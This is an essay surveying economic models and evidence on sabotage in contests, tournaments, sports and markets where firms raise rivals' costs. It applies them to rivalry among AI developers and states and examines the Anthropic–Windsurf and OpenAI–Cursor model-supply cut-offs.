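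Incentives also depend on how strongly the contest rewards output. Modellers represent this by raising each competitor's output to a power. When two competitors are level, doubling that power doubles the value of both a unit of effort and a unit of damage. Beviá and Corchón (2024) describe a trade-off between meritocracy and sabotage, since contests that respond strongly to effort may also give competitors a strong incentive to sabotage. If a ministry awards the licence strictly to the best bid, each bidder has more reason to improve its own bid and to spoil a rival's.

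### Whether sabotage raises total spending

Konrad finds that sabotage may raise both lobbying effort and the dissipation rate, which is the share of the prize's value that competitors spend trying to win it. Without sabotage, two equal lobbyists together spend half the prize's value, five spend 80% and ten spend 90%, and each additional lobbyist always raises total spending. With sabotage, an additional lobbyist adds its own spending but also weakens everyone's reason to sabotage, so total spending can rise or fall.

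Extra ways to compete can raise or lower spending, depending on how the different kinds of effort combine. In *Additive Multi-Effort Contests*, Hausken (2016) treats negative campaigning as a kind of effort that adds to a lobbyist's own total, like speeches and canvassing. Lobbyists with more options then choose a cheaper mix and use up less of the prize. He contrasts this with an earlier model by Maria Arbatskaya and Hugo Mialon, in which kinds of effort multiply one another and having more of them increases spending. Negative campaigning in Hausken's model does not reduce any particular rival's output, so it leaves out the harm that defines sabotage. Shinohara models teams whose members can sabotage their own teammates, and finds that adding teams always uses up more of the prize, with or without sabotage, while adding members to each team can raise or lower the amount.

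The discouraging effect of sabotage is clearest in a model where competitors choose sabotage before productive effort, as in *Productive versus destructive efforts in contests* (Amegashie, 2012). Sabotage in this model raises the rival's cost per unit of output instead of destroying finished output. This produces the threshold described earlier, above which a larger prize increases only sabotage.

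In a simple version with two competitors, each unit of output costs 1 at the start, and each side can raise the other's unit cost by 1 for every 50 it spends on sabotage. When the two sides are level, the gain from raising the rival's unit cost by 1 is about the prize divided by four times the current unit cost. With a prize of 100, the gain is 25, which is less than the 50 it costs, so neither side sabotages. With a prize of 200, the gain equals the cost. Above 200, each side sabotages until the other's unit cost has risen enough to bring the gain down to 50.

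| Prize | Unit cost after sabotage | Output of each side | Each side's spending on output | Each side's spending on sabotage | Share of the prize used up | Each side's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 50% | 25 |
| 200 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% | 50 |
| 400 | 2 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 75% | 50 |
| 800 | 4 | 50 | 200 | 150 | 87.5% | 50 |

In this contest, each side's output is also the prize divided by four times the unit cost, so it stays at 50. Without sabotage, a prize of 800 would have led each side to produce 200. The competitors gain nothing from the larger prize because they spend all of the increase on raising each other's costs and paying the higher costs that result. Sabotage can therefore discourage output and raise total spending at the same time.

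This weakens Chowdhury and Gürtler's argument that sabotage can do good where lobbying is wasteful. In the last row of the table, the competitors use up 700 of the 800, compared with 400 without sabotage. Sabotage saves society money only if it deters more spending than it costs, and in this example it deters none, because each remaining unit of output now costs more.

Their example of a politician exposing a rival's lie is more convincing. The exposure damages the rival's chances and so counts as sabotage, but it also informs voters and discourages lying. The usefulness of lobbying is also disputed. Amegashie's overview cites several economists who argue that lobbying gives officials valuable information. If they are right, sabotage that discourages lobbying could do harm.

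### Who pays to stop the leader

The dispersion effect becomes a problem for the competitors themselves when one is ahead and the others all want to slow it down. Suppose the leader's output is 2 and two laggards produce 1 each. Laggard A can either remove one unit from the leader's output or add one unit to its own.

| | Leader's chance | Laggard A's chance | Laggard B's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
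| At the start | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| A removes a unit from the leader | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| A adds a unit of its own | 40% | 40% | 20% |

A's sabotage raises its own chance of winning by 0.083 and B's by the same amount, although only A has paid for it. Adding a unit of its own lobbying raises A's chance by 0.15, so A would rather build if the two cost the same. Sabotage is worth 56% as much to A as building. A's odds of 1 to 3 give an estimate of only a third, but that estimate is accurate only for small changes, and a single unit is large in a contest this small.

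If the prize is worth 100 and the attack costs 10, neither laggard will attack, since each would gain only 8.3, even though their combined gain of 16.7 exceeds the cost. If the attack costs 5, either would attack if it were sure the other wouldn't, but each would prefer to free-ride, benefiting from the attack while the other pays for it.

When the competitors behind the leader differ, the one that gains most from sabotaging the leader is the most likely to pay for it. Suppose the outputs are 4, 3 and 1. Cutting the leader's output by one unit raises the runner-up's chance of winning by 5.4 percentage points and the last competitor's by 1.8. If both value the prize at 100 and the attack costs 4, the runner-up would profit even if it paid the full cost, and the last competitor would benefit without paying. But if the last competitor valued the prize at 400, the attack would be worth 7.1 to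 it, giving it more reason to pay than the runner-up.

In *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize*, Kyung Hwan Baik and Dongwoo Lee model a contest between two groups, such as two regions competing for an airport, in which some members of each group would benefit from winning and others would be harmed. Members can spend money to help their own group win or to sabotage its bid. In equilibrium, at most one member of each group spends anything. Depending on the model's parameters, that is either the member with the most to gain, who helps the bid, or the member with the most to lose, who sabotages it.

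Suppose that in each region the airport is worth 100 to a developer and 60 to a hotel owner, and would cost a nearby household 20. The developer spends 25, a quarter of the prize, as in any duel. Another unit of spending would then raise the region's chance of getting the airport by one percentage point. That is worth 1 to the developer, which just covers the cost, but only 0.6 to the hotel owner, who therefore spends nothing. The household also spends nothing, because a unit of sabotage would be worth only 0.2 to it if sabotage is as effective as support. If the household instead stood to lose 100, and the developer and the hotel owner each stood to gain 20 or less, the household would spend 25 on keeping the airport away and the others would spend nothing.

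In Baik and Lee's setting, saboteurs attack their own group's bid, whereas laggards in a race attack an outsider, the leader. The saboteurs also share one outcome, since the whole region gets the airport or doesn't, while two laggards remain rivals after they have slowed the leader. The reasoning about who contributes to sabotage still applies to a race. Once the competitor with the most at stake has spent until another unit of sabotage is only just worth its cost, that unit isn't worth the cost to anyone else. This complete free-riding depends on every unit costing the same for everyone. If each successive unit cost its buyer more, several members would contribute, though the one with the most at stake would still contribute the most.

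### Several trailing AI powers against one leader

The outputs 2, 1 and 1 could represent the computing capacity that three AI powers can use to train their systems. If destroying a unit of capacity cost as much as building one, each trailing power acting alone would gain more by building. If destroying it cost a tenth as much, either trailing power would gain more by attacking the leader, even though the other would share the benefit. Free-riding would then affect which of them attacked, and perhaps how soon, more than whether either did.

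In the example, two allied laggards who care about their combined chance of winning would attack the leader rather than build if both cost the same, although each would build if it acted alone. Removing a unit from the leader raises their combined chance by 16.7 points. If A builds a unit instead, A gains 15 points and B loses 5, so the pair gains only 10. Allies can also agree on sabotage more easily than on one member's expansion, which comes partly at the other's expense.

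For small amounts of damage, the odds rule also works for an alliance, using its combined chance of winning. If the leader has 80% of all output, even a perfect alliance of everyone else has odds of only 1 to 4, so a unit of damage is worth a quarter as much to the alliance as a unit built. Sabotage is then attractive only if it takes much less effort than building or removes a large share of the leader's output at once. Corrupting the software that all of the leader's training runs depend on would remove a large share, unlike destroying one building among many.

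Two allies can make an attack worthwhile by sharing its cost. If the attack costs 10 and gains each ally 8.3, neither would profit from paying for it alone, but each comes out 3.3 ahead by paying 5. Either ally would do better if the other paid everything, so the agreement needs some way of enforcing payment. The leader is also likely to retaliate against whoever launched the attack, and an ally who sent only money may escape. The ally that carries out the attack therefore has to demand more in return when the attack is more dangerous.

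*Sabotage in team contests* gives theoretical support to the idea that a common opponent can reduce free-riding. It compares team contests with and without sabotage, where members contribute to a joint effort. Without sabotage, some members leave the work to others. With sabotage, there is a single equilibrium, in which free-riding is no longer a concern and some members are not discouraged by the prospect of attack. But team members share a result, and trailing AI powers would do so only if each regarded the other's victory as nearly as good as its own.

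The share model also assumes that a competitor cares only about winning. A country with no AI programme has no chance of winning, so in the model it gains nothing from damaging anyone, and a country with a small programme gains very little. But either might fear what the leader would do after winning. Adding that fear to the model gives even the weakest country a reason to sabotage the leader or help pay for sabotage, and the runner-up may then no longer be the country with the most at stake.

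## Sports and multi-round tournaments: which competitor gets attacked

In a share contest where sabotage destroys a fixed amount of output, a competitor gains equally from sabotaging any rival, because its chance of winning depends only on its share of total output. The choice of target matters more in sports and office promotions, because the prize goes to whoever ranks first and some rivals are more likely than others to keep the competitor from winning.

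Chowdhury and Gürtler trace the idea to Martin Shubik's 1954 analysis of three-person shooting contests. Suppose all three people fire at the same moment, and each aims at the better shot of the other two. The first never misses, the second hits 80% of the time, and the third hits 50% of the time. After one volley, the first has a 10% chance of being alive, the second is certainly dead, and nobody has aimed at the third.

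### Why the strongest rival is the usual target

Münster (2006), in *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation*, applies similar reasoning to rank-order tournaments with at least three competitors who know one another's abilities. Sabotaging one rival helps only if the saboteur also beats all the others. A weak competitor therefore gains more from sabotaging the favourite than from sabotaging the middling one, because it beats the middling one fairly often but seldom beats the favourite.

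If luck follows a Gumbel distribution, a common assumption, a small unit of damage to a rival raises the saboteur's chance of winning by the product of their two chances. Suppose three competitors have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%. A unit of damage to the favourite adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 to the weakest competitor's chance, while a unit of damage to the runner-up adds 0.06. The runner-up also gains most by attacking the favourite, and the favourite gains most by attacking the runner-up.

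These attacks narrow the gaps between competitors. In the simplest version of Münster's model, a unit of sabotage destroys a unit of output, and a saboteur's cost depends only on its total sabotage. Suppose everyone sabotages everyone, and A has a better chance of winning than B. Then C can improve its own chance at no extra cost by moving a unit of sabotage from B to A. C gains from such shifts until A and B have the same chance. Since the argument applies to every pair, all competitors end up equally likely to win, whatever their abilities.

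In the example below, A, B and C compete for a prize worth 90. C is weaker than A and B, so effort and sabotage each cost C twice as much. Each competitor engages in half as much sabotage as effort, because sabotage sets back only one of two rivals.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Sabotage committed | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Sabotage suffered | 35 | 35 | 5 |
| Output left | 25 | 25 | 25 |
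| Chance of winning | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Expected winnings | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Cost | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Net gain | 10 | 10 | 20 |

C produces half as much as A and B but wins as often, and comes out further ahead because they spend twice as much for the same chance. If each had an alternative worth 15, only people like C would enter, and the contest would be certain to pick one of the least able. Münster uses this to explain why talented people may stay out. Competitors who expect such an outcome also have less reason to improve their skills.

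With two able competitors and one weaker one, chances of winning are fully equal only if the weaker one's costs are at most 2.5 times the others'. With one able competitor and two weaker ones, the limit is 1.6 times. Beyond these limits, everyone else aims all their sabotage at the strongest competitor, who still has the best chance. The ablest gain least under the usual cost curves, but if the cost of effort rises steeply enough, they work hardly any harder than the rest, bear lower costs, and come out ahead.

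### When rivals attack someone else

In Kong-Pin Chen's 2003 model, each further attack on the same victim does less damage, whoever launches it. After several rivals have attacked the favourite, the next attacker may gain more by targeting someone else, so the competitor with the highest expected output does not necessarily suffer most. Münster traces his disagreement with Chen to this assumption, since attacks by different rivals add up in his model. Münster's assumption seems to suit rivals who each spoil a different part of someone's work, while Chen's suits rivals who all go after the same weak point.

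Competitors can also be attacked because they are less able or easier to hurt. Münster extends his model to "easy victims", such as newcomers who depend on colleagues for information, and finds that they suffer more sabotage and win less often than equally productive colleagues who are harder to hurt. In *A Note on Sabotage in Collective Tournaments*, Gürtler (2005) finds that teams sabotage only the less able members of the other team. When members depend on one another's work and each member's extra effort brings diminishing returns, this reduces the other team's output the most.

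Münster's argument doesn't apply to a duel, where each side has only one rival to attack. *Contests with multiplicative sabotage effect* studies duels in which sabotage cuts the rival's output by a percentage, and finds that the more productive side isn't always attacked more. The favourite and the underdog gain equally from cutting the other's output by the same small percentage, so which of them attacks more depends on which can do so more easily. The claim that an AI leader will be the main target therefore rests partly on there being at least three serious competitors, or on the leader being easier to hit.

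### Why equal players may not work in the first round

Most real contests last long enough for competitors to see who is ahead. Gürtler and Münster (2009), in *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments*, model three players who compete over two rounds for a prize V. In each round a player can work, which moves it one step forward and costs nothing. It can also sabotage one rival, which moves that rival one step back and costs k. The players see one another's positions between rounds, and ties are broken at random. The cost k is small, less than an eighteenth of the prize.

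In this example, the prize is 100 and k is 5. Everyone works in the last round because there is no later round in which working could hurt them. The table shows what happens when one player starts that round ahead of two tied rivals. The last column adds a case outside the original model, in which the rivals wrongly believe that all three players are tied.

| Leader's lead | Leader's expected payoff | Each rival's expected payoff | Leader's payoff if the lead is secret |
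|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.3 | 28.3 | |
| 1 step | 0 | 45 | 95 |
| 2 steps | 45 | 20 | 100 |
| 3 steps | 100 | 0 | 100 |

With three competitors, a one-step lead is worse than no lead, because both rivals attack the leader, who falls behind them and is certain to lose. If the lead is two steps, the attacks only bring the leader level with the rivals, and the leader sabotages one of them to knock it out of the tie. If the lead is three steps, the rivals can't catch up, so they don't attack the leader.

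In the first round, all three players are level. A player who only works will be one step ahead in round two and will get nothing. A player who works and sabotages a rival can expect 23.3, one who only sabotages can expect 15, and one who does nothing can expect 28.3. So nobody works, although work is free. If sabotage were impossible, or cost more than a third of the prize, all three would work in both rounds.

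The game has another equilibrium in which all three players work in the first round. It depends on the players expecting one another to sabotage whoever gets ahead less heavily. Gürtler and Münster find this less plausible, because the leader is the natural target. The prediction that players will be idle in the first round therefore depends on what they expect their rivals to do, and a group with different expectations could avoid the idleness.

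The first round can also go badly for a player who starts behind. Suppose two players start level and a third starts one step back. If those positions last into the final round, the two leaders attack each other, the third player attacks one of them, and the third player has the best chance of winning. The leaders try to prevent this by pushing the third player too far back to catch up early on. With the same prize and cost, each leader attacks the third player in round one about 90% of the time, while the third player attacks each leader about 8% of the time.

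### Keeping interim results secret

If players could not see one another's positions, working in the first round could only help them. In *Information Policy in Tournaments with Sabotage*, Gürtler, Münster and Nieken (2013) study what an organiser should disclose when becoming a leader attracts sabotage. In their laboratory experiments, summarised by Chowdhury and Gürtler, groups of three competed over several rounds. Participants who led at the start of the final round suffered more sabotage, and the prospect of it reduced effort in earlier rounds.

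Competitors may also hide their own strength. In Ishida's two-player model, each player's ability is private information, and able players conceal theirs early on to avoid being sabotaged later. In another model by Gürtler and Münster, being sabotaged hurts psychologically as well as materially, and contestants may even help rivals or damage their own work in the early rounds to avoid standing out.

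Organisers have reasons unrelated to sabotage for withholding results. *Procuring New Ideas* (Bossard, Möller and Roux, 2026) finds that in an innovation tournament, information about a rival's performance acts as a substitute for prize money. With a large prize, contestants invest most when they learn nothing about their rival. With a smaller prize, it is best to tell them who is ahead, and with an even smaller prize, it is best to tell them the scores. The paper's laboratory experiment supports the theory, but participants also behaved in ways the theory did not predict.

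Secrecy can be hard to keep up, because workers can learn from an employer's silence. Gürtler and Harbring model an employer who cannot promise in advance what she will disclose, and who reveals interim results when the workers' performances are not too different. Workers who understand this and hear nothing can conclude that somebody is well ahead.

### Sabotaging a possible later opponent

In a knockout competition, a player can gain by interfering in a match they aren't playing in. *Sabotaging Potential Rivals* (Amegashie and Runkel, 2005) models two semi-finals and a final, each as an auction in which everyone pays their bid. Before the semi-finals, any player can spend resources to help the weaker player in the other semi-final, which indirectly sabotages the stronger one.

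Suppose four players value the prize at 100, 80, 60 and 40, with higher values representing greater ability. The strongest plays the third-strongest in one semi-final, and the second-strongest plays the weakest in the other. Without interference, the two strongest almost certainly meet in the final, and the strongest can expect a net gain of 20. If the strongest spends 5 to help the weakest, the weakest has a 71% chance of beating the second-strongest. A final against the weakest is worth 60 to the strongest, so its expected net gain rises to about 29. However, the third-strongest now also hopes to meet the weakest in the final and fights harder. As a result, the strongest loses its own semi-final about 15% of the time.

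No other player sabotages in this arrangement, and total productive effort across the two rounds falls. If the two strongest players meet in a semi-final, nobody sabotages, because any help the strongest gave the weakest player would benefit its own semi-final opponent just as much.

A leading AI power might likewise prefer a weak challenger to a strong one and help a third country overtake the runner-up. But in the model, the help wears off before the final. A weak rival would keep the chips or trained AI systems it was given, so the leader would be strengthening its next opponent.

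### Evidence from the field

Sport is where most of the field evidence comes from, because referees record fouls and the rules sometimes change.

Spain's top football division raised the reward for a win from two points to three between the 1994–95 and 1995–96 seasons. A draw stayed at one point, so the gap between winning and drawing doubled. Luis Garicano and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta found that teams responded by starting matches with more attackers and defenders and fewer midfielders, and that fouls increased. They read the extra attackers as productive effort and the extra defenders as sabotage. The fouls are better evidence of sabotage, because defending is also a normal part of play. Corral and his colleagues compared the same two seasons and found that teams that were ahead became more likely to have a player sent off after the change. This fits the incentive, since a leading team that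 conceded an equaliser now lost two points instead of one.

Deutscher and colleagues studied sabotage in German professional league matches. In their model, the abler team concentrates on productive effort because it gets more out of it, while the weaker team turns to sabotage. As the model predicted, the weaker side committed more of the fouls. Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter found a similar pattern in judo world championships, where they counted penalties for hindering an opponent's attack. Lower-ranked fighters incurred more of these penalties, and fighters incurred more of them against higher-ranked opponents. Men and women did not differ significantly.

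Both results could arise because the weaker side has more chances to foul. The better team has the ball more and the better fighter attacks more, so the other side has more attacks to stop. An underdog would probably foul more even if it had never thought about whom to sabotage. The results also don't test Münster's mechanism, which needs at least three competitors, because each match has only two sides.

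Brown and Chowdhury studied horse races, which have many competitors, using British records to compare ordinary races with handicaps, in which higher-ranked horses carry more weight. As intended, the weights made the top-ranked horse less likely to win. But the handicaps also had more incidents of jockeys bumping other horses or blocking their paths, which the researchers class as sabotage. This fits the duel calculation, in which an attack is worth most when the two sides are evenly matched. Some of the extra incidents could be accidents, since evenly matched horses presumably spend more of a race close together.

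The best test of whether looking strong attracts attack may be a study of birds. Male satin bowerbirds wreck one another's decorated nests, and Chowdhury and Gürtler cite a study by Madden in which there was more destruction of nests artificially decorated with an exaggerated number of berries. The extra berries changed how impressive the owner looked but not his ability.

Evidence from workplaces is weaker and mixed. Some psychological studies that Münster cites find that victims of workplace bullying are more punctual, accurate and ambitious than their colleagues, which he reads as rivals attacking the strongest. Others find that victims are unassertive and bad at handling conflict, which fits his idea that some people are attacked because they are easy victims. Psychologists often explain the first pattern by group norms instead, and these studies don't rule that out.

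The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, in its list *Articles in Refereed Journals*, summarises a natural experiment with professional teams that met in two-stage ties from unequal starting positions. Theory predicted that the leading team would work harder in the second stage or sabotage to protect its lead, and that the trailing team would take more risks. The data supported none of these predictions. This is only one setting, but it is a reason to be cautious about the finding that Spanish teams fouled more when they were winning.

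### Visible milestones in an AI race

AI developers reach milestones that others can see, such as a record score on a public test or the release of a new system. If each milestone is a step in Gürtler and Münster's race, a leader's reason to conceal one depends on how its lead compares with what its rivals can destroy. In the table above, secrecy turns a worthless one-step lead into a near-certain win. Secrecy is worth 55 with a two-step lead and adds nothing with a three-step lead. A leader that far ahead might even prefer to publish, since rivals who know they can't catch up have no reason to attack.

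In the model, a three-step lead is safe only because the two rivals can each take away just one step. If a single attack could wipe out a year's progress, a leader would need a much larger lead before it could safely be open.

The incentive to hide also disappears when sabotage is expensive. In the model, sabotage stops once its cost reaches a third of the prize. A company that broke into a competitor's data centre would face prosecution, which may push the cost above that level. States have less to fear from courts, so the argument for concealment is stronger for a government programme than for a company worried only about other companies. A company might start hiding results if it came to expect attacks from a foreign state.

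Secrecy has drawbacks that the model leaves out. A company publishes results partly to attract customers, investors and staff, and it would lose some of each if it hid its best system. Rivals can also learn something when a company suddenly stops publishing, as the workers in Gürtler and Harbring's model learn from silence. And a rival that can't tell who is ahead may attack a competitor that was never a threat.

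The prediction that the most able competitors will stay out applies poorly to AI rivalry. In Münster's model, staying out is no worse than entering, spending nothing and losing. But a state that expects a rival's victory to threaten its security would still face that threat if it left the race, so it seems likelier to continue in secret. The weaker incentive to invest may carry over. If rivals can use sabotage to pull any leader back level with them, spending more to get ahead gains less than it appears to.

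Sport provides good evidence that competitors respond to stakes, since their behaviour changed when a new rule altered the points for a win. I would put much less weight on the size of the effects. A foul is punished by a free kick or a card, a referee sees most fouls within seconds, and the victim usually plays on. An attack on an AI project might stay hidden for months and could set off a conflict whose damage exceeds the value of the prize. Still, the handicap races suggest a risk worth taking seriously, that policies meant to help trailing AI powers catch up could give everyone more reason to attack, though this evidence comes from competitors who could not ignore the referee.

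## Technology firms that raise their rivals' costs

In the contests described so far, competitors sabotage one another to improve their chance of winning a prize. Companies that sell the same product can also gain from sabotage through the market price. If one company's costs rise, it sells less, the price goes up, and its competitors earn more on everything they sell. When a company does this to its competitors on purpose, economists call it raising rivals' costs. A company might buy more of a scarce material than it needs, or buy the supplier its competitors depend on.

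### How a rival's higher costs become profit

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) gave the first formal model of this strategy. Suppose two firms sell the same product, the price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs either firm 40 to make. A firm earns the most by producing half of what remains after subtracting its unit cost and the other firm's output from 100. If both produce 20, neither can earn more by changing its output, since half of 100 − 40 − 20 is 20. Now suppose the first firm raises the rival's unit cost to 46.

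| | Both unit costs 40 | Rival's unit cost 46 |
|---|---|---|
| First firm's output | 20 | 22 |
| Rival's output | 20 | 16 |
| Price | 60 | 62 |
| First firm's profit | 400 | 484 |
| Rival's profit | 400 | 256 |
| Buyers' gain | 800 | 722 |

Buyers' gain is the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid. The first firm would pay up to 84 to bring about this change. The rival loses 144 and buyers' gain falls by 78, a combined loss of 222.

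The first firm can profit even if the strategy raises its own costs too. Salop and Scheffman's condition is that the market price must rise by more than the firm's average cost does at its original output. In the next table, the rival's unit cost is again 46, but the strategy also raises the first firm's unit cost.

| Rise in first firm's unit cost | Rise in price | First firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
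| 0 | 2 | 484 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 427 |
| 3 | 3 | 400 |
| 4 | 3.33 | 374 |

Raising a rival's cost stops being profitable when the firm's own cost rises by 3, half as much as the rival's. A firm could use an industry-wide wage rise this way if its rival employs more labour per unit of output. In *Raising rivals' fixed costs*, Hviid and Olczak trace the idea to Oliver Williamson's 1968 analysis of higher wages, which was prompted by a case against an American mining firm.

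When one firm raises a rival's costs, its other rivals also gain, as they do in Konrad's lobbying contests. If three firms each have a unit cost of 40, each earns 225. Raising one firm's cost to 46 lifts the profit of each of the other two to about 272. Both gain about 47, although only one of them paid for the strategy.

### Why a firm might prefer this to a price war

Predatory pricing means selling at a loss to drive a competitor out, then charging more once it has gone. In the example, the first firm could cut its price to 35. If the rival stopped selling, the first firm would have to supply all 65 units that buyers want at that price, and would lose 325 a year instead of earning 400. Once alone in the market, it could charge 70 and earn 900 a year, 500 more than before. It would need almost a year and a half of monopoly to make up for each year of the price war, and the rival could return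 as soon as the price went up.

A price war also hurts the predator, and a rival that knows this has reason to wait. Salop and Scheffman argue that raising a rival's costs is more credible than a price war because it can be profitable immediately, even if the rival stays in the market. The predator also doesn't need large cash reserves. In a longer article, Salop and Scheffman (1987) add that the predator doesn't necessarily need market power in the usual sense, and they apply the model to buying up inputs and to mergers with suppliers.

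The price rises immediately only if the extra cost grows with output. If the rival faces a one-time cost of 100, say for rewriting its software, its best output is still 20, the price stays at 60, and the first firm gains nothing unless the rival leaves the market. Hviid and Olczak find that such fixed costs can raise or lower rivals' profits and consumers' welfare. In a technology race, though, a one-time cost could help the leader even if prices never change, because it takes money and engineers away from the rival's next system.

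### When the supplier is also a competitor

A firm is especially well placed to raise a rival's costs when the rival buys from it. In a follow-up paper, Salop and Scheffman mention that a dominant firm might refuse to sell a scarce input to potential rivals at any price. It could also keep selling the input but lower its quality, which economists who study telephone companies call sabotage. Local telephone companies sold network access to long-distance carriers while competing with them, or hoping to. Nicholas Economides showed in 1998 that a monopoly supplier in this position can gain by giving competitors poorer quality than its own subsidiary receives. David Mandy argued in a 2000 review of such models that whether sabotage is profitable depends on factors such as how much the supplier earns from selling access.

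Their disagreement is easier to follow with the same two firms. Suppose the rival needs one unit of the first firm's input for each unit it makes. The first firm is better off if the profit per unit of input is below the value in the last column.

| First firm's action | Gain from its own product | Units of input no longer sold | Pays if profit per unit of input is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the input worse, adding 6 to the rival's unit cost | 84 | 4 | 21 |
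| Refuses to sell, and the rival switches supplier at an extra 6 a unit | 84 | 20 | 4.2 |
| Refuses to sell, and the rival has no other supplier | 500 | 20 | 25 |

Making the input worse is profitable over a much wider range than cutting off a customer who can go elsewhere, because the supplier keeps most of its sales. But a supplier free to set its own price could earn another 96 by charging 6 more instead, which would hurt the rival just as much. Sabotage by a supplier therefore makes most sense where a regulator or contract fixes the price, as in telephone access. AI companies mostly set their own prices, so one that only wanted to burden a competing customer could charge that customer more.

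### Anthropic and Windsurf

Windsurf made an AI coding tool whose users could choose among models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude. In June 2025, Windsurf announced that Anthropic was ending nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for three Claude models with less than a week's notice. Windsurf had some capacity from other providers, but not enough to meet demand at such short notice, according to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025). Varun Mohan, Windsurf's chief executive, said the company had wanted to pay for the full capacity, The American Bazaar reported.

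Anthropic first said it had cut Windsurf's access to Claude to give priority to lasting partnerships. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, then confirmed that the main reason was the reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf. He said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and also cited limited computing resources, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). The purchase was still unconfirmed, and Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic (update)* (2025) noted that Windsurf was still independent as far as the public knew.

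The less flattering explanation is that Anthropic wanted to weaken a product that its main competitor was about to own, much as a player in a knockout tournament might interfere with a possible later opponent. The revenue Anthropic gave up would help distinguish the explanations. If it was short of computing capacity, it could sell the capacity it took from Windsurf to other customers at the same price, so the cut-off cost it nothing. If it had capacity to spare, it lost revenue, which is harder to explain unless it benefited from Windsurf's difficulties.

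The timing suggests that Windsurf's ownership mattered more than computing capacity. By mid-July OpenAI's deal to buy Windsurf had collapsed, and Cognition, another maker of AI coding tools, had agreed to buy it instead. On 16 July Cognition announced that paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model. New computing capacity could have arrived that week, but the change of buyer is a simpler explanation.

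That still doesn't make the episode sabotage. Anthropic had no obligation to supply a competitor, and a customer that loses a supplier is usually no worse off than if the two had never dealt. The short notice is harder to defend on those grounds. With three months to prepare, Windsurf could have bought capacity elsewhere and spared its users much of the disruption, and Anthropic would still have avoided selling to OpenAI. A shortage of computing capacity would be a reason for haste, but Anthropic published nothing that would let an outsider check how severe it was.

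### OpenAI and Cursor

SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, agreed in June to buy the maker of Cursor, a coding tool, for $60 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX aimed to compete with coding products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The purchase closed on 14 August. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, proposed 12 November as the final date, and said it would not supply future models in the meantime.

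OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* attributes the decision to distrust. OpenAI wrote that Twitter had broken its contract after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. The violation concerned distillation, which means training one company's model on the outputs of another's. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed OpenAI to cancel for a limited time after Cursor changed owners, and OpenAI said it was giving the longest notice the contract provided.

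Others saw the withdrawal as a competitive move. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that it made access to models "a competitive instrument" and strengthened Codex. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reported that he also said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic.

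That figure weakens the competitive explanation. Cursor already offered other companies' models and had released one of its own with SpaceX in July, so losing OpenAI's could raise its costs only slightly. Developers could also have kept using OpenAI's models inside Cursor by paying OpenAI directly, and a supplier trying to cripple Cursor would have wanted to prevent that. The refusal to supply Astra, OpenAI's next and most capable model, was potentially more damaging, because developers might leave a coding tool that lacked the best model.

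The terms OpenAI would accept for continued supply are a good test of its motive. Better safeguards against distillation would satisfy a company that feared misuse, but not one that wanted Cursor to fail. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI extended access on 12 November instead of ending it. On 2 December the two companies announced an agreement that kept OpenAI's models in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, and added Astra. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (The Standard, 2026) reported that the deal included stronger protections on how SpaceX could use the models and their outputs, and that neither side disclosed the financial terms.

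This outcome fits OpenAI's stated reason better than it fits sabotage, but it also fits a third possibility, that OpenAI used the deadline to bargain for better terms. According to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, OpenAI has not explained its change of mind, the safeguards remain vague, and one unconfirmed theory is that the company wanted more revenue before going public. Whatever the motive, OpenAI never cut off supply to existing users, so the harm to Cursor was mainly uncertainty and a few months without the newest models.

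### What competition law requires

Companies in the United States may generally refuse to sell to competitors. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main law on monopolies, applies only to a company that has monopoly power or is dangerously close to getting it, and that gains or keeps that power by excluding others rather than by offering a better product. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld liability against a ski operator that ended a long-standing joint ticket with its smaller competitor and turned down profitable sales. In *Trinko* (2004), the Court described *Aspen Skiing* as at or near the outer limit of liability.

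Economists and lawyers have argued about how far the law should restrict conduct that raises rivals' costs. Krattenmaker and Salop (1986), in *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, propose asking whether the conduct puts rivals at a cost disadvantage large enough for the defendant to raise its own price. A shorter piece on the same argument, *Exclusion and Antitrust*, cites the aluminium producer Alcoa, which allegedly paid electric utilities not to supply its competitors. Alcoa did not want the electricity, so the payments would make sense only if it gained from its competitors' higher costs. The article's other example is AT&T, which a court found liable in 1983 for raising the costs of new long-distance carriers.

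The law professor Wesley Liebeler objected that American courts had rightly moved away from compensating companies just because a competitor had made business harder for them. Plaintiffs now usually have to show harm to competition, which in the two-firm example would mean showing that the price rose from 60 to 62. This is much harder to prove than a rise in the rival's costs, because prices move for many reasons.

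Neither cut-off looks likely to fail this test. Windsurf and Cursor could both buy models from several companies, no single supplier controlled the market, and nothing suggests that the price of coding tools rose. The result would be different if one company's model became so much better than the rest that no coding tool could survive without it.

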